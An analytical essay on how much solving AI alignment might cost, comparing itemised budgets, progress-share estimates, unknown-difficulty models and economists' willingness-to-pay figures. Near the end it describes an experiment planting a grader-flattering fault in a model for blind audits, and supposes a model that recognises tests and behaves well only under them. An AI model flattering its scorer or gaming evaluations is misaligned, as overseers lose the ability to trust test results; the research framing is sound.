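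In 2026 the research group CaML polled 15 alignment researchers and readers of an online forum on disputed claims about alignment, including where the next dollar would do the most good. It plans to compare the two groups' answers in a later report. Vague wording would make the answers almost useless, and one reader declined to take part because his could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. CaML replied that more precise questions might put people off.

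Pilot interviews would help to find such ambiguities. AI Impacts tested its new 2023 questions this way, mostly on computer science graduate students. A survey on cost could also give a random half of its respondents a different version that asks for the probability that 10,000, 100,000 or a million person-years would be enough. If the two halves gave very different answers, the results would depend more on the wording than on what people knew.

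If a survey defines "solved" by the actual level of risk, nobody may ever be able to check whether that level has been reached. A survey could instead ask when a panel of experts will agree that the problem is solved, but people can easily misread the results. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

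Researchers should publish individual answers as well as an average, because experts can disagree widely even about clearly defined problems. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes P versus NP. Another quarter gave 30 percent. Respondents should also say whether they work on AI safety and whether their income depends on funding for it, so that readers can compare their answers with everyone else's.

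## How can the total cost be calculated?

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, invited questions on an online forum. The user WikipediaEA asked him to imagine that an aligned AGI existed and to estimate how many dollars had been spent on aligning it, across all of human history. For comparison, the user gave the cost of the Manhattan Project and the share of it classed as research and development, 3.7 percent.

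Shlegeris seems never to have answered. Another user replied that they had no sensible answer either, but thought that progress depended at first on getting good people to do conceptual work, and that the field would later need a lot of money, perhaps more than Open Philanthropy then had. Shlegeris did answer a related question from WikipediaEA about how much MIRI could achieve if it spent all its savings in one year. He thought it would probably make less progress than in two normal years.

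One can estimate the total cost by adding up the cost of the research programmes that seem necessary, by scaling up past spending based on the share of the work already done, or by admitting ignorance and spreading probability over a wide range of totals. None of these methods includes the cost of applying a solution to each new generation of models.

### Adding up research programmes

An engineer who prices a bridge lists its parts and prices each one. The equivalent for AI safety is to work out

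people × years × cost per person-year + compute + testing

for every research programme and add up the results.

Lists of research programmes already exist. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety research that it wanted to fund. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, sorts the field into more than 70 programmes. It estimates that over 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, adjust models' behaviour by correcting their outputs. McAleese counted only 90 safety researchers at four of the largest companies, so the total depends heavily on whose work counts as safety. The review estimates that only 5 to 10 people work on another programme, *Aligning what?*, which studies the alignment of whole institutions and economies as well as single AI systems.

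The budget below is an invented example. The 500 people in the first row match the review's estimate. Labour costs $300,000 per person-year, which is 2,000 hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used. The other inputs are made up.

| Programme | People | Years | Labour | Compute | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting known faults | 500 | 10 | $1.5B | $2.0B | $0.5B | $4.0B |
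| Interpretability | 300 | 10 | $0.9B | $0.6B | $0.1B | $1.6B |
| Scalable oversight | 200 | 10 | $0.6B | $0.6B | $0.3B | $1.5B |
| Containing misaligned systems | 200 | 10 | $0.6B | $0.3B | $0.3B | $1.2B |
| Theory | 100 | 20 | $0.6B | none | none | $0.6B |

The total is $8.9 billion for 14,000 person-years, and it would be rough even with real inputs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that one group had 1 to 10 people, and the group's leader later corrected the number to 2. The review was also meant to show funders how much money each programme had received, but it reports that this "proves to be hard".

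Better records would fix those errors, but they would still leave out programmes that nobody has started. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write a paper about. It lists 24 programmes that could help with specifying human values, but only 6 that could help with corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An estimate based on existing programmes will therefore allocate most of the money to work that researchers already know how to begin.

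Someone who drew up a list in 2019 would have made a large mistake of this kind. Few safety researchers had thought about aligning chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, yet much of the field now studies them. The blog The Counterfactual similarly complains that plans for spending the new AI fortunes mostly involve scaling up existing fellowships and research groups.

If there is a one in three chance that safety also needs an unlisted programme costing $30 billion, the average total rises from $8.9 billion to $18.9 billion. More than half of the new total then comes from the programme's probability and cost, and nobody could look up either number.

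Adding up the costs of every programme can also make the estimate too high, because some programmes are alternatives. If either interpretability or scalable oversight would be enough on its own, a funder needs only one of them to work. But nobody knows which one will, so the funder may still have to pay for both.

### Pricing a single plan

A single worked-out plan is easier to price, because its author has to say what it needs. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. People would build a formal model of the world with help from AI systems close to human level, and would check the model line by line. They would also write down the harms they wanted to prevent. Developers would then train an AI inside the world model and use software to prove that it avoids those harms. Finally, the AI would act in the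 real world for a limited period, such as a week, so that people could start again if they disliked the results.

Davidad thinks the world model would be one of the most significant scientific projects in history but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Published figures for the collider range from about $5 billion to $9 billion, depending on what they include.

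Even if he is right about the price, money alone would not make the plan work. It also needs an accurate world model that doesn't take too long to run, a good enough list of harms, software that can handle proofs about very large neural networks, and an AI that stops when its time runs out. If each condition had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, the plan would have about a 6 percent chance of working. A funder who backed such plans one after another, at $5 billion each, would spend $80 billion on average before one succeeded. The 50 percent figures are invented, and real plans would probably share some weaknesses, which would make a long run of failures more likely.

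Some of the plan's costs are also hard to estimate. The plan uses infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for making decisions when people cannot assign probabilities to every possible outcome. One of its developers estimated that only three people fully understood it. Kolly and Segerie add that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. This would cost the companies a great deal, but a research budget would not include that cost.

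Part of this work has since received funding. A later comment on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* gives the budget of davidad's programme at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, as $74 million over four years. The commenter judged that the non-technical parts of the plan were on schedule but the technical parts were not. By March 2024, davidad had added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* saying that the ARIA programme made his early draft largely outdated. Any cost estimate based on that draft would have needed redoing.

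### Working back from the share already done

Dearnaley's method avoids the need for a list. If the field has done a known share of the work, then

total work = work so far / share done.

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that the field is about 10 percent of the way there, or perhaps 20 percent. He estimates the work so far at roughly 10,000 person-years, the middle of his range. If that is 10 percent of the work, the total is 100,000 person-years. His figures allow a total as low as 18,000 (3,600 / 0.2) or as high as 270,000 (27,000 / 0.1). At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, the central total would cost $50 billion, with a range of $9 billion to $135 billion. Dearnaley does not give these totals, but they follow from his numbers.

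The low estimate of $9 billion covers only the more conceptual work. It comes from dividing by 0.2, but Dearnaley's 20 percent figure leaves out the slow, detailed work that he hopes AI systems will be able to do in a few years under close supervision. The full cost would therefore be higher.

A reader objected that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the age of steam. Dearnaley replied that he had based his 10 percent estimate overwhelmingly on progress in the past five years or so, which already reflects modern tools. His reply suggests a lower total. In a field that grows by 20 percent a year, about 60 percent of all the work so far was done in the last five years. If those 6,000 person-years produced all of the 10 percent, the remaining 90 percent would take another 54,000. Adding the 10,000 person-years already spent would give a total of 64,000 instead of 100,000.

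A larger danger is that people judge progress by the number of problems solved, when the hardest problems take most of the work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a field with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they will have solved 86 when they are halfway through the work. Dearnaley expects something similar in alignment and quotes the old joke that the last 20 percent of a job takes another 80 percent of the time. If that were literally true and each of the first eight tenths took 10,000 person-years, the total would be 160,000 person-years, at a cost of $80 billion.

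Dearnaley is fairly certain that the field is less than 40 percent done, but he is not as sure about the lower limit. If it is 1 percent done, the total would be a million person-years and the cost $500 billion. Someone who believes that current work will not help at all with superintelligence would put the share at zero, in which case the formula cannot be used to calculate a total.

### What does a person-year cost?

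A cost of $500,000 per researcher per year is reasonable for the 600 full-time researchers counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Estimated spending for 2025, including compute, is $270 million to $450 million, or $450,000 to $750,000 per researcher.

But Dearnaley counts far more people. If the field has grown by 20 percent a year and done 10,000 person-years of work, about 1,800 people must work in it now. Many of the additional people are academics or part-time researchers, who probably use less compute and earn less than staff at AI companies. Multiplying his total by $500,000 therefore overstates the cost at today's prices.

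A fairer calculation uses the narrower count for both labour and price. That count implies 2,900 to 3,500 person-years of work so far. If this is 10 percent of the total, the whole task needs 29,000 to 35,000 person-years from full-time specialists. At $450,000 to $750,000 per person-year, it would cost $13 billion to $26 billion, assuming part-timers and academics contribute for free. This range is better supported than $50 billion, but it relies on the same guess about how much of the work is done.

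Future work may cost a very different amount, because research on the largest models needs far more compute than theory does. The table below uses $3 million as the highest price, the upper end of the range assumed earlier for a safety researcher at a leading company.

| Cost per person-year | 18,000 person-years | 100,000 person-years | 270,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $4.5B | $25B | $68B |
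| $500,000 | $9B | $50B | $135B |
| $3 million | $54B | $300B | $810B |

If AI systems do much of the research, the price of a human person-year will matter less.

### How far would faster growth get?

Dearnaley also uses his 10 percent figure to estimate where the field will be in five years. When a field has long grown by 20 percent a year, the total work it has done grows at the same rate. At that rate, in five years it will have done 1.2^5, or about 2.5 times, as much as it has now. If 10 percent of the work needed is done today, about 25 percent will be done by then, or about 50 percent if today's figure is 20.

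He then imagines that growth rises at once to 50 percent a year. After five years the field would employ 7.6 times as many people, but most of them would have arrived too recently to have done much. If the work done so far is 1, the total after five years is

1 + (ln 1.2 / ln 1.5) × (1.5^5 − 1) = 4.0,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten percent becomes about 40 percent, and 20 percent becomes about 80.

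A field that is 10 percent done needs about 12.6 years to finish at 20 percent growth and 7.5 years at 50 percent growth. The total cost is the same in both cases because the calculation treats every person-year as equally useful.

That assumption favours rapid hiring. If research speed rises only with the square root of headcount, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.5, five years at 20 percent growth moves the field from 10 percent to 16 percent, while 50 percent growth moves it to 18 percent. The faster-growing field would do twice as much paid work for an extra 2 percentage points, so Dearnaley's projection is best read as an upper limit on what hiring could achieve.

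### When nobody knows the order of magnitude

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt proposed a way of handling problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values.

He gives each problem a difficulty, D. People solve the problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before then. They don't know D, but they may be able to name a lower limit x and an upper limit y. He then assumes that every doubling of total effort between those limits is equally likely to be the one that brings success. This is called a log-uniform prior, because the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is

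ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If the limits for AI safety were 1 and 10 million person-years, the first 10,000 person-years would have had a 57 percent chance of solving the problem. They did not solve it, so D must be larger than 10,000. Cotton-Barratt's model removes the part of the range that people have already covered and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. Writing B for the upper limit, the chance that the next doubling of total effort succeeds is

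ln 2 / ln(B/z).

With z = 10,000 and B = 10 million, this is 0.69 / 6.91, or 10 percent, because it takes about ten doublings to get from 10,000 to 10 million, and each has the same chance.

The median is the point where success is as likely as not. It lies halfway along the logarithmic scale, at √(zB), or about 316,000 person-years. The mean, or average, is

(B − z) / ln(B/z),

which is about 1.4 million person-years. At $500,000 each, the median costs $158 billion and the mean about $720 billion. Both totals include the work already done.

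The upper limit of 10 million is a choice. It is about three times Dearnaley's figure for all the work on rocketry up to the end of Apollo, but nothing about AI safety requires the true difficulty to be below it. Other limits give very different results:

| Upper limit (person-years) | Chance for next doubling | Median total | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 100,000 ($50B) | 215,000 ($107B) |
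| 10 million | 10% | 316,000 ($158B) | 1.4 million ($720B) |
| 100 million | 7.5% | 1 million ($500B) | 10.9 million ($5.4T) |

The largest totals dominate the mean, so it depends mostly on the chosen limit. Raising the limit tenfold hardly changes the chance for the next doubling and roughly triples the median, but it multiplies the mean by about seven. With a limit of 10 million person-years, a total between 1 million and 10 million is exactly as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000, but the higher range contributes 90 percent of the mean and the lower one less than 1 percent.

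The amount of work already done matters much less. If the field has done only 3,000 person-years, the median falls to about 173,000, but the mean falls only to about 1.2 million.

### Is the model any good?

The model deliberately assumes very little knowledge about the problem, and people often know more. Under the model, a field with 10,000 person-years behind it, growing by 20 percent a year, would have a more than 2 percent chance of completely solving alignment within the next year. Most safety researchers would find that far too high. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges the same difficulty with fusion, where people can see that an extra $100 today will not produce a working reactor.

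One remedy is to combine his model with Dearnaley's judgement. If the field is certainly less than 40 percent done, the total must be above 25,000 person-years. Ruling out smaller totals and keeping the upper limit at 10 million raises the median to 500,000 person-years and the mean to about 1.7 million.

Cotton-Barratt lists other exceptions. A task may include some predictable routine work, which sets a minimum cost. Boiler inspection set one for steam engines, and routine testing of AI models may set one for AI safety. People may also know a slow but certain way to finish a task, which sets a maximum cost, but no such method is known for AI safety.

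He also discusses an older proposal by Fallenstein and Mennen, who used a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. After z person-years of work without success, the chance that the total will exceed k times z is k^(−α), where α sets how quickly large totals become unlikely. If α is 0.15, the next doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of success, the same as before, but the median total is about a million person-years instead of 316,000, and the mean is infinite. Two people can therefore agree on the value of the next few years' work and still disagree widely about the total.

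A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* saw no reason to expect real problems to follow a Pareto distribution and asked whether any set of solved problems did. Mathematics offers some indirect support for the log-uniform version. Mathematicians seem to prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, even though the number of mathematicians has been growing roughly exponentially. If so, each doubling of effort yields about the same amount of progress. But alignment, unlike a conjecture, has no exact statement or agreed test of success.

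A single threshold also oversimplifies a field that contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that if the problems' difficulties vary widely and have little to do with their benefits, each doubling of spending should add roughly the same amount of benefit. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* connects this rule to the assumption that a problem's importance and tractability stay constant as spending on it grows. For AI safety, the benefits of solving individual problems may not add up. If one unsolved problem is enough to make a superintelligence dangerous, solving all the others may bring little safety, and the cost of the whole task depends on the hardest problem.

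### Why there may be no average

The log-uniform model assumes that the problem has a solution. If there is instead a 1 percent chance that no amount of work could solve it, the average is 99 percent of 1.4 million plus 1 percent of infinity, which is infinite. A chance of one in a billion would have the same effect. The average is finite only if the estimator assumes that the problem is certainly solvable or leaves out the cases where it is not.

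A chance that the problem is impossible affects the median less than the mean. With the same limits as before, a 10 percent chance of impossibility raises the median from 316,000 to about 464,000 person-years, and a 30 percent chance to about 1.4 million. At 50 percent or more there is no median either, because no finite effort, even beyond the limit B, has an even chance of success.

Continued failure also makes it more likely that the problem is impossible to solve. Someone who initially puts that chance at 10 percent and watches the field go from 10,000 to 100,000 person-years without success should raise it to about 14 percent. The rise is small because a long search was already likely under the model.

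A funder can still plan a budget by deciding when to stop. Suppose they would give up after a million person-years in total, and there is a 10 percent chance that the problem is impossible to solve. The average total would then be about 530,000 person-years, or $265 billion at $500,000 per person-year, with a 60 percent chance of success. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) also uses the model to compare expected benefits with spending, which usually matters more to a funder than the average total.

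### Comparing the answers

The final column of the table gives the log-uniform model's result for each of the four estimates, assuming a limit of 10 million person-years and no chance that the problem is impossible to solve. For the itemised budget, the calculation adds the 14,000 planned person-years to the 10,000 already done.

| Estimate | Cost | Assumption that moves it most | Chance that the effort is enough |
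|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised budget | $8.9B, future work only | No essential programme is missing | 13% |
| Share done | $50B | The field is 10% done | 33% |
| Unknown difficulty, median | $158B | The upper limit | 50% |
| Unknown difficulty, mean | $720B | The upper limit | 72% |

Within Dearnaley's ranges, the amount of past work changes the total cost by a factor of 7.5, while the share of the work already done changes it by a factor of 2. The share is still the weaker input, because nobody knows how to measure it and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Researchers could narrow the range for past work by counting people more carefully.

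The itemised method is the best choice for work that people can already describe, such as correcting known faults, but it is a poor way to price the whole problem because the estimate looks most precise where the list is least complete. Dividing the amount spent so far by the share of the work done is reasonable for someone who can say which parts of today's research will still work on a superintelligence, and that person can defend a total in the tens of billions of dollars. Anyone else would do better to give a median, probably between $50 billion and $500 billion, along with the upper limit it assumes, and not give an average.

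## How much would it be worth paying?

A family might pay $5,000 to be certain of never losing its home in a fire, but a smoke alarm costs $20. The $5,000 is a ceiling on what the family should spend on fire safety, not an estimate of what fire safety costs. Several economists have estimated a similar ceiling for AI safety.

### The price of a small risk of death

The best-known estimate is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

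Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than the $85,000 or so that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies 20 years away, people could spread the payment out at $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. The sum ignores future generations and treats human extinction as no worse than the total of the individual deaths.

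Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by working, travelling and shopping less. He accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 percent of them.

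Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the probability is near the bottom of the range that experts give. But they compare a risky future with one that is certain to go well, so the figure is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely. A government that can only reduce the risk needs to know how much its spending would reduce it.

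### Jones's model

Jones deals with partial solutions by assuming a curve. If δ₀ is the risk of extinction without any spending, φ the share of it that money can remove, and ξ the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove, then the risk after spending x years' worth of GDP is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^x].

In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to about 0.63 percent. No amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

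People in the model choose how much income to give up over the next ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. They should keep spending until the last dollar's worth of lost consumption matters to them as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. These are some of Jones's results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
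| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People care modestly about future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

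For the last row, Jones adds a future population the same size as today's. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the optimal amount to spend.

Because he doesn't know the true inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The initial risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With modest altruism, the average rose to 18.4 percent, and optimal spending was zero in only 15 percent of the runs.

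### A problem with the units

These shares are hard to reconcile with the basic calculation. In the baseline, 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years is about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and gets about 120 after allowing for age and discounting. People in the model pay the chosen share of income for ten years, but his formula counts only one year of payments. Putting 120 into the formula reproduces his 15.8 percent. Counting all ten years changes the baseline answer to zero, because even the first dollar spent then buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

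This recalculation is not in the paper, and the two economists who commented on the paper, discussed below, don't raise the point. If the recalculation is right, the share of simulations in which the best choice is to spend nothing would rise from a third to more than four fifths, by a rough estimate. Modest altruism would bring the baseline back up to about 2.7 percent of GDP a year.

With the same curve and consistent units, spending also becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the median answer to most versions of AI Impacts' question about extinction, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

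A result from computer security supports the lower figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Jones's curve stays within the same limit when both are expressed in the same units. Half of his 1 percent risk is removable, so the relevant loss is $50,000 per person and the limit is about $18,000, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

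### What does a dollar of safety spending buy?

The weakest input is the reduction in risk per dollar. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, reduces Jones's argument for a 1 percent risk to one line:

best spending per person = elasticity × $100,000.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones tentatively suggests that it is at least 0.01. At 0.01, it would be worth spending $1,000 per person, or $340 billion in total for the United States. At 0.001, the total falls to $34 billion, and at zero, it would not be worth spending anything.

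Jones has no data on this number, and his wording has become more careful. In January 2025, he called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP, a figure that relies on the 0.01. By March he had changed this to "could be optimal". In an August slide, he described the basic calculation as incomplete without an answer to the question "how effective is mitigation?"

His simulations handle the uncertainty by treating every value in a wide range as equally likely. They include the possibility that the money achieves very little, but not that it does harm, for example by paying for safety research that also speeds up dangerous capabilities. Averaging over invented ranges also can't replace evidence about what the money would buy.

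The next table shows how much the result depends on this input. It uses Jones's other baseline values, consistent units and an American GDP of $31 trillion. The first column is the cost of removing half the removable risk.

| Cost of removing half | Best spending each year for ten years | Removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | Nothing | None |
| $10 trillion | $360 billion (1.2% of GDP) | 22% |
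| $3 trillion | $620 billion (2.0%) | 76% |
| $300 billion | $160 billion (0.5%) | 98% |
| $30 billion | $26 billion (0.09%) | 99.8% |

A large willingness to pay does not by itself justify a large budget, because the best budget is small if the problem is very cheap to solve and zero if it is too expensive. Jones's baseline cost is also far higher than the estimates in the previous section, which put the median total between $50 billion and $500 billion. A $500 billion solution would cost about $1,500 per American and would be worth $50,000 to each of them if it removed the half of the risk that Jones considers removable.

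A funder can also do without the curve. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending $100 billion pays off if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 34,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, but it is easier to judge whether a programme could plausibly achieve it than to guess how much spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk.

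### Could anyone spend it?

Jones publicly recommends spending less than his model's average. In his August slides, he calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify, and a Stanford article by Gilson (2026) gives his minimum as 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is roughly 700 to 1,100 times the estimated spending on technical safety research in 2025. The field is already short of experienced people and could not use that much money well.

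Supporters can reply that the first money should build capacity by training researchers, paying mentors and founding organisations. If spending doubled every year from $450 million in 2025, it would reach $100 billion in about eight years, which is within Jones's ten-year period. At the 49 percent annual growth that Chuzeville's scenario requires, it would take 13 or 14 years. This reply supports a budget that starts small and grows fast, but it is much weaker if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

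Funders also have to choose between spending early and investing the money to spend more later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* notes that earlier work favoured waiting, but concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. Training researchers is an obvious place to start, since those trained this year can train others later.

The willingness to pay also covers measures other than research. During the pandemic, Americans paid mainly by giving up economic activity, so nobody had to find useful projects for 4 percent of GDP. A slowdown in AI development would work the same way, because people would give up income and medical progress while they wait. Jones's options include slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Lashkari doubts that anyone can cleanly separate spending on safety from decisions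 about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

### What do people pay to avoid extinction?

Governments spend far less on some other threats to humanity than Jones's method implies they should. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says Jones's core conclusion seems "incontrovertible" but compares it with American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the programme spent at most about $3 billion to lower the risk to the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth only $7,500 per person.

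The asteroid figures are rough, and Chevalier assumes that each dollar reduced the risk by the same amount. Spending may also be low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, rather than because they oppose asteroid defence, which only 9 percent of Americans did in a survey she cites. But her comparison shows that a government may not pay what a life is officially worth.

Free-riding is another obstacle. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but research that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. Chevalier adds that if one country restricts its AI companies, others may take more risks to catch up. Because the research protects everyone, the most it would be worth paying is higher for the world as a whole than Jones's figure, which counts only American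 lives.

### Rules that set a share

Some researchers instead ask for a fixed share of AI budgets, which requires no estimate of the risk and grows with the industry. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP. A third of that would be roughly $100 billion a year, the amount Jones finds easy to justify, though a third of research and development budgets alone would be less.

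No leading company is known to have adopted the one-third rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

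OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

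The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute then doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount each year would have come to about 5 percent of the company's total over four years, and 5 percent each year would have come to little more than 1 percent.

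OpenAI now also spends compute on safety monitoring. The system it introduced in 2026 adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is a running cost of using present methods and is unrelated to the 2023 promise, though the percentage is the same.

It may also be better to vary the share of compute devoted to safety over time. Gan models a company that takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if it devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety throughout. Raising that share to about 15 percent, by taking compute away from serving customers, lowers the chance to 58 percent. For the same loss of service to customers, using 26 percent early on and 5 percent later lowers it to 52 percent, because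 early discoveries protect the company for longer. These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions about danger and how well safety research works, so the ranking of the two plans is more informative than the percentages.

Any such rule needs someone to check what counts as safety research, and some of that research also makes models more capable. A company could meet its quota by relabelling work it had already planned. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate came from one week of best-effort labels, and a regulator could not enforce a quota with records like that.

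## What evidence would tell a cheap problem from an expensive one?

The cost estimates so far run from about $9 billion to $720 billion, and some researchers doubt that any sum would be enough. Most of these views fall into three cases. In the cheap case, improved versions of today's methods will work even for superintelligence, and the total cost is in the low tens of billions of dollars or less. In the expensive case, a solution exists but needs methods that nobody has yet. In the unsolvable case, no amount of work would produce a solution. If the problem could be solved with one simple idea that nobody has found yet, it counts as expensive here, because the search could take decades even if the idea costs little to use.

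### What each case predicts

| Observation | Cheap | Expensive | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do fixes carry over to stronger models? | Most do, with small adjustments | Many fail after a few generations, and researchers need new ones | All fail eventually, and so do their replacements |
| Does progress rise with spending? | Yes, on hard problems as well as easy ones | Slowly, with jumps when somebody finds a new method | Only on faults that are easy to measure |
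| Do known failures recur in new forms? | Rarely | Often, until new methods arrive | Always, in forms that are harder to spot |
| Do auditors find faults planted in test models? | Nearly always, however capable the model | Less often as models improve, until better tools arrive | Less and less often, whatever the tools |
| Do separate lines of research converge? | Soon, on a few methods that work | Late, after long disagreement | Never, or only on reasons why nothing works |

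These predictions are judgements, since no field has solved this problem before. An expensive problem also looks like an unsolvable one for a long time, because in both cases fixes fail and old faults return. Researchers can tell them apart only when a new method keeps working or somebody proves that no method can.

Planting a fault in a model is useful because the researchers who plant it know what a test should find. Hubinger describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model documents about an imaginary kind of AI that flatters the system scoring its answers. They then trained the model to show some of the habits in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training. Researchers can give such a model to colleagues who don't know what is wrong with it and see whether they find the fault.

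Convergence is the hardest of the five to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both reward models for following written principles, and both try to shape behaviour through their choice of training data. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became better aligned around the same time in late 2025. But the companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

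### How far one result should move an estimate

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.4 that the problem is cheap, 0.4 that it is expensive and 0.2 that it is unsolvable (all the numbers here are invented). Researchers then find that a fix for deception still works on the next generation of models. The person thinks the probability of this result, called its likelihood, was 0.8 if the problem is cheap, 0.4 if it is expensive and 0.2 if it is unsolvable. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.52.

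| Case | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Expensive | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Unsolvable | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 8% |

Three independent results of this kind would raise the chance of the cheap case to 88 percent.

Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves well in them, whatever it does elsewhere. The likelihood becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.98, in the cheap case, and 0.94 and 0.92 in the other two. Because these likelihoods are so close, the updated probabilities are about 41, 39 and 19 percent, almost the same as before the test. Repeating the test adds very little evidence if the model recognises it every time.

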